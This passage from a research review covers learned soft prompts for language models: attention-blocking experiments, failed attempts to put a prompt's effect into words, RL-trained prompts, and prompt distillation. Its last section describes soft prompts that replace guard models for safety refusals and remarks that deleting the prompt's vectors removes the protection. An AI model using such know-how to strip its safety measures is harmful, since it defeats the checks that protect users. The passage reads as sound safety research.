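Of the six models, only GPT-OSS had vectors that hardly changed direction, with a median cosine of 0.999, or a turn of less than three degrees. Yet its prompt closed 86.8% of the gap, while the starting values closed 2%. Neither the word nearest to a vector nor the distance between them indicates how much the vector has learned.

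### How the response uses the prompt

A prompt could change how the model reads the question, or it could act on the answer while the model writes it. The researchers separated these routes by blocking attention to the prompt from some positions. They used 60 of the answers, cut to 4,096 tokens, and measured how much of the prompt's improvement remained:

| Positions that could attend to the prompt | Improvement kept |
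|---|---|
| Only the response | 80% |
| Only the input, including the question | 33% |
| None | about 1% |

Most of the effect therefore comes from response tokens attending directly to the prompt. The first two percentages add up to more than 100, so the effects of the two routes must partly overlap.

The prompt also evidently gives different response tokens different information, rather than pushing them all in one direction. With only the response attending to the prompt, the researchers took one layer and replaced what each response token received from the prompt with the average over all response tokens. The share of the improvement retained fell from 80% to 28%. Variation between tokens would make sense if some points in a solution need checking and others don't. The effect of the prefixes that Petrov and colleagues examined hardly varied between tokens, so this prompt seems to make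 better use of its length.

### Can the effect be put into words?

Written instructions closed little of the gap when they replaced the soft prompt, which suggests that the prompt does not simply mean "check your work". The researchers tried three. An instruction to question each intermediate result before moving on closed 2.1% of the gap, and a longer version that also called for a second method and for unusual cases closed 1.6%. A neutral instruction to read the problem carefully closed 1.1%. Raising the model's reasoning-effort setting from medium to high closed none of it.

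The best instruction therefore did about as well as the soft prompt's random starting values. The researchers conclude that a soft prompt "does not learn a message that can be put into words".

The experiment shows that these instructions fail, but it is too small to support such a general claim, since it covers one prompt for one model and only two hand-written instructions about checking. SALVE tested many candidate sentences to find descriptions that worked, although the behaviour there had come from a written instruction. Other methods could search for better wording here. *RLPE* (2026), for example, uses RL to train a model to write prompts for hard reasoning problems. The prompt writer receives ten of another model's attempts, with its reasoning and the correct answers, and training scores each prompt by how accurate the other model becomes.

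The measure is also demanding, because an instruction that made the model check its work more often might close little of the gap if the model worded its checks differently from the expert. The researchers did not report how the instructions affected the model's accuracy or how often it checked its results. As in the earlier tests of descriptions, the model may also be poor at following the instruction.

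Describing a behaviour is also different from causing it. The researchers' own evidence suggests that the description "it checks its intermediate results" is partly right, but it leaves out which results the model checks, when it checks them and when it stops. A full account of those choices might be very long, but the experiment does not show that it is impossible.

Ordinary text can sometimes produce much of RL's effect without describing it. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made every answer from Olmo-3-7B, a model without RL, begin with the same two tokens, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the RL version of the model. The two models' predictions differed most at the first two tokens of an answer and much less after that.

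"Okay" works because the model learned from earlier training data, where the word begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one part of Olmo's data. When the researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy, compared with 2.4% without the replacement. A person who found "Chicken" in a learned prompt could not guess that it starts a chain of reasoning.

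Two ordinary tokens would probably achieve less with GPT-OSS-Swallow, which had already learned, before RL, to write out its reasoning. Still, the result makes it risky to infer from a few failed instructions that no text could work. The CSPD paper tested sensible instructions, but the most effective text may not be sensible.

### Other uses in reinforcement learning and safety training

Soft prompts can also learn from RL directly, without an expert to copy. In *How You Begin is How You Reason*, Xu, Chen and Chen (2026) trained pairs of soft prompts on mathematics problems while keeping the model frozen. One prompt started from the embeddings of a written instruction to set up equations, and the other from those of an instruction to split the problem into cases. Training rewarded correct answers and added a small reward when a classifier could tell from an answer which prompt had produced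 it.

After training, answers with the equation prompt contained more equations and algebra, and answers with the other prompt contained more cases and checks. The starting text therefore still described each prompt's style fairly well, but it did not explain the gain in accuracy. With Qwen3-4B-Base, average accuracy on GSM8K was 59.7% without a prompt, 53.5% with the untrained instructions and 76.1% with the trained prompts. RL on all the weights reached 86.6%.

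In *One Student, Many Teachers*, Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a soft prompt for each task, then train the model's weights to reproduce the prompted model's predictions without the prompts, which are then discarded. On four tasks, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 21.2% before training, 50.4% with a separate prompt for each task, and 56.2% after a single model had learned from all four prompts. They argue that supervised training, which they used for the prompts, can add new capabilities, while RL mainly draws out existing ones. Their evidence is that the model's likely next tokens moved closer to those of the prompted model, which shows that the model changed but not that it gained new knowledge.

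A soft prompt can replace the guard model that some systems use to read each answer and swap unsafe ones for a refusal. The guard roughly doubles the memory these systems need. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues, 2026) trains a soft prompt of 100 vectors to make small models refuse where the guard would have stepped in and answer normally elsewhere. On a set of harmful requests unlike the training data, safety scores for two of the models rose by about 20%, with under 1% more memory. LoRA adapters of the same size consistently improved safety less. A larger model from the same family as the guard judged the answers, so it may share some of the guard's mistakes.

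The safety prompt made the model somewhat less useful. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model running on a phone, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. The protection is also easy to remove, since anyone who can delete the prompt's 100 vectors gets the original model back.
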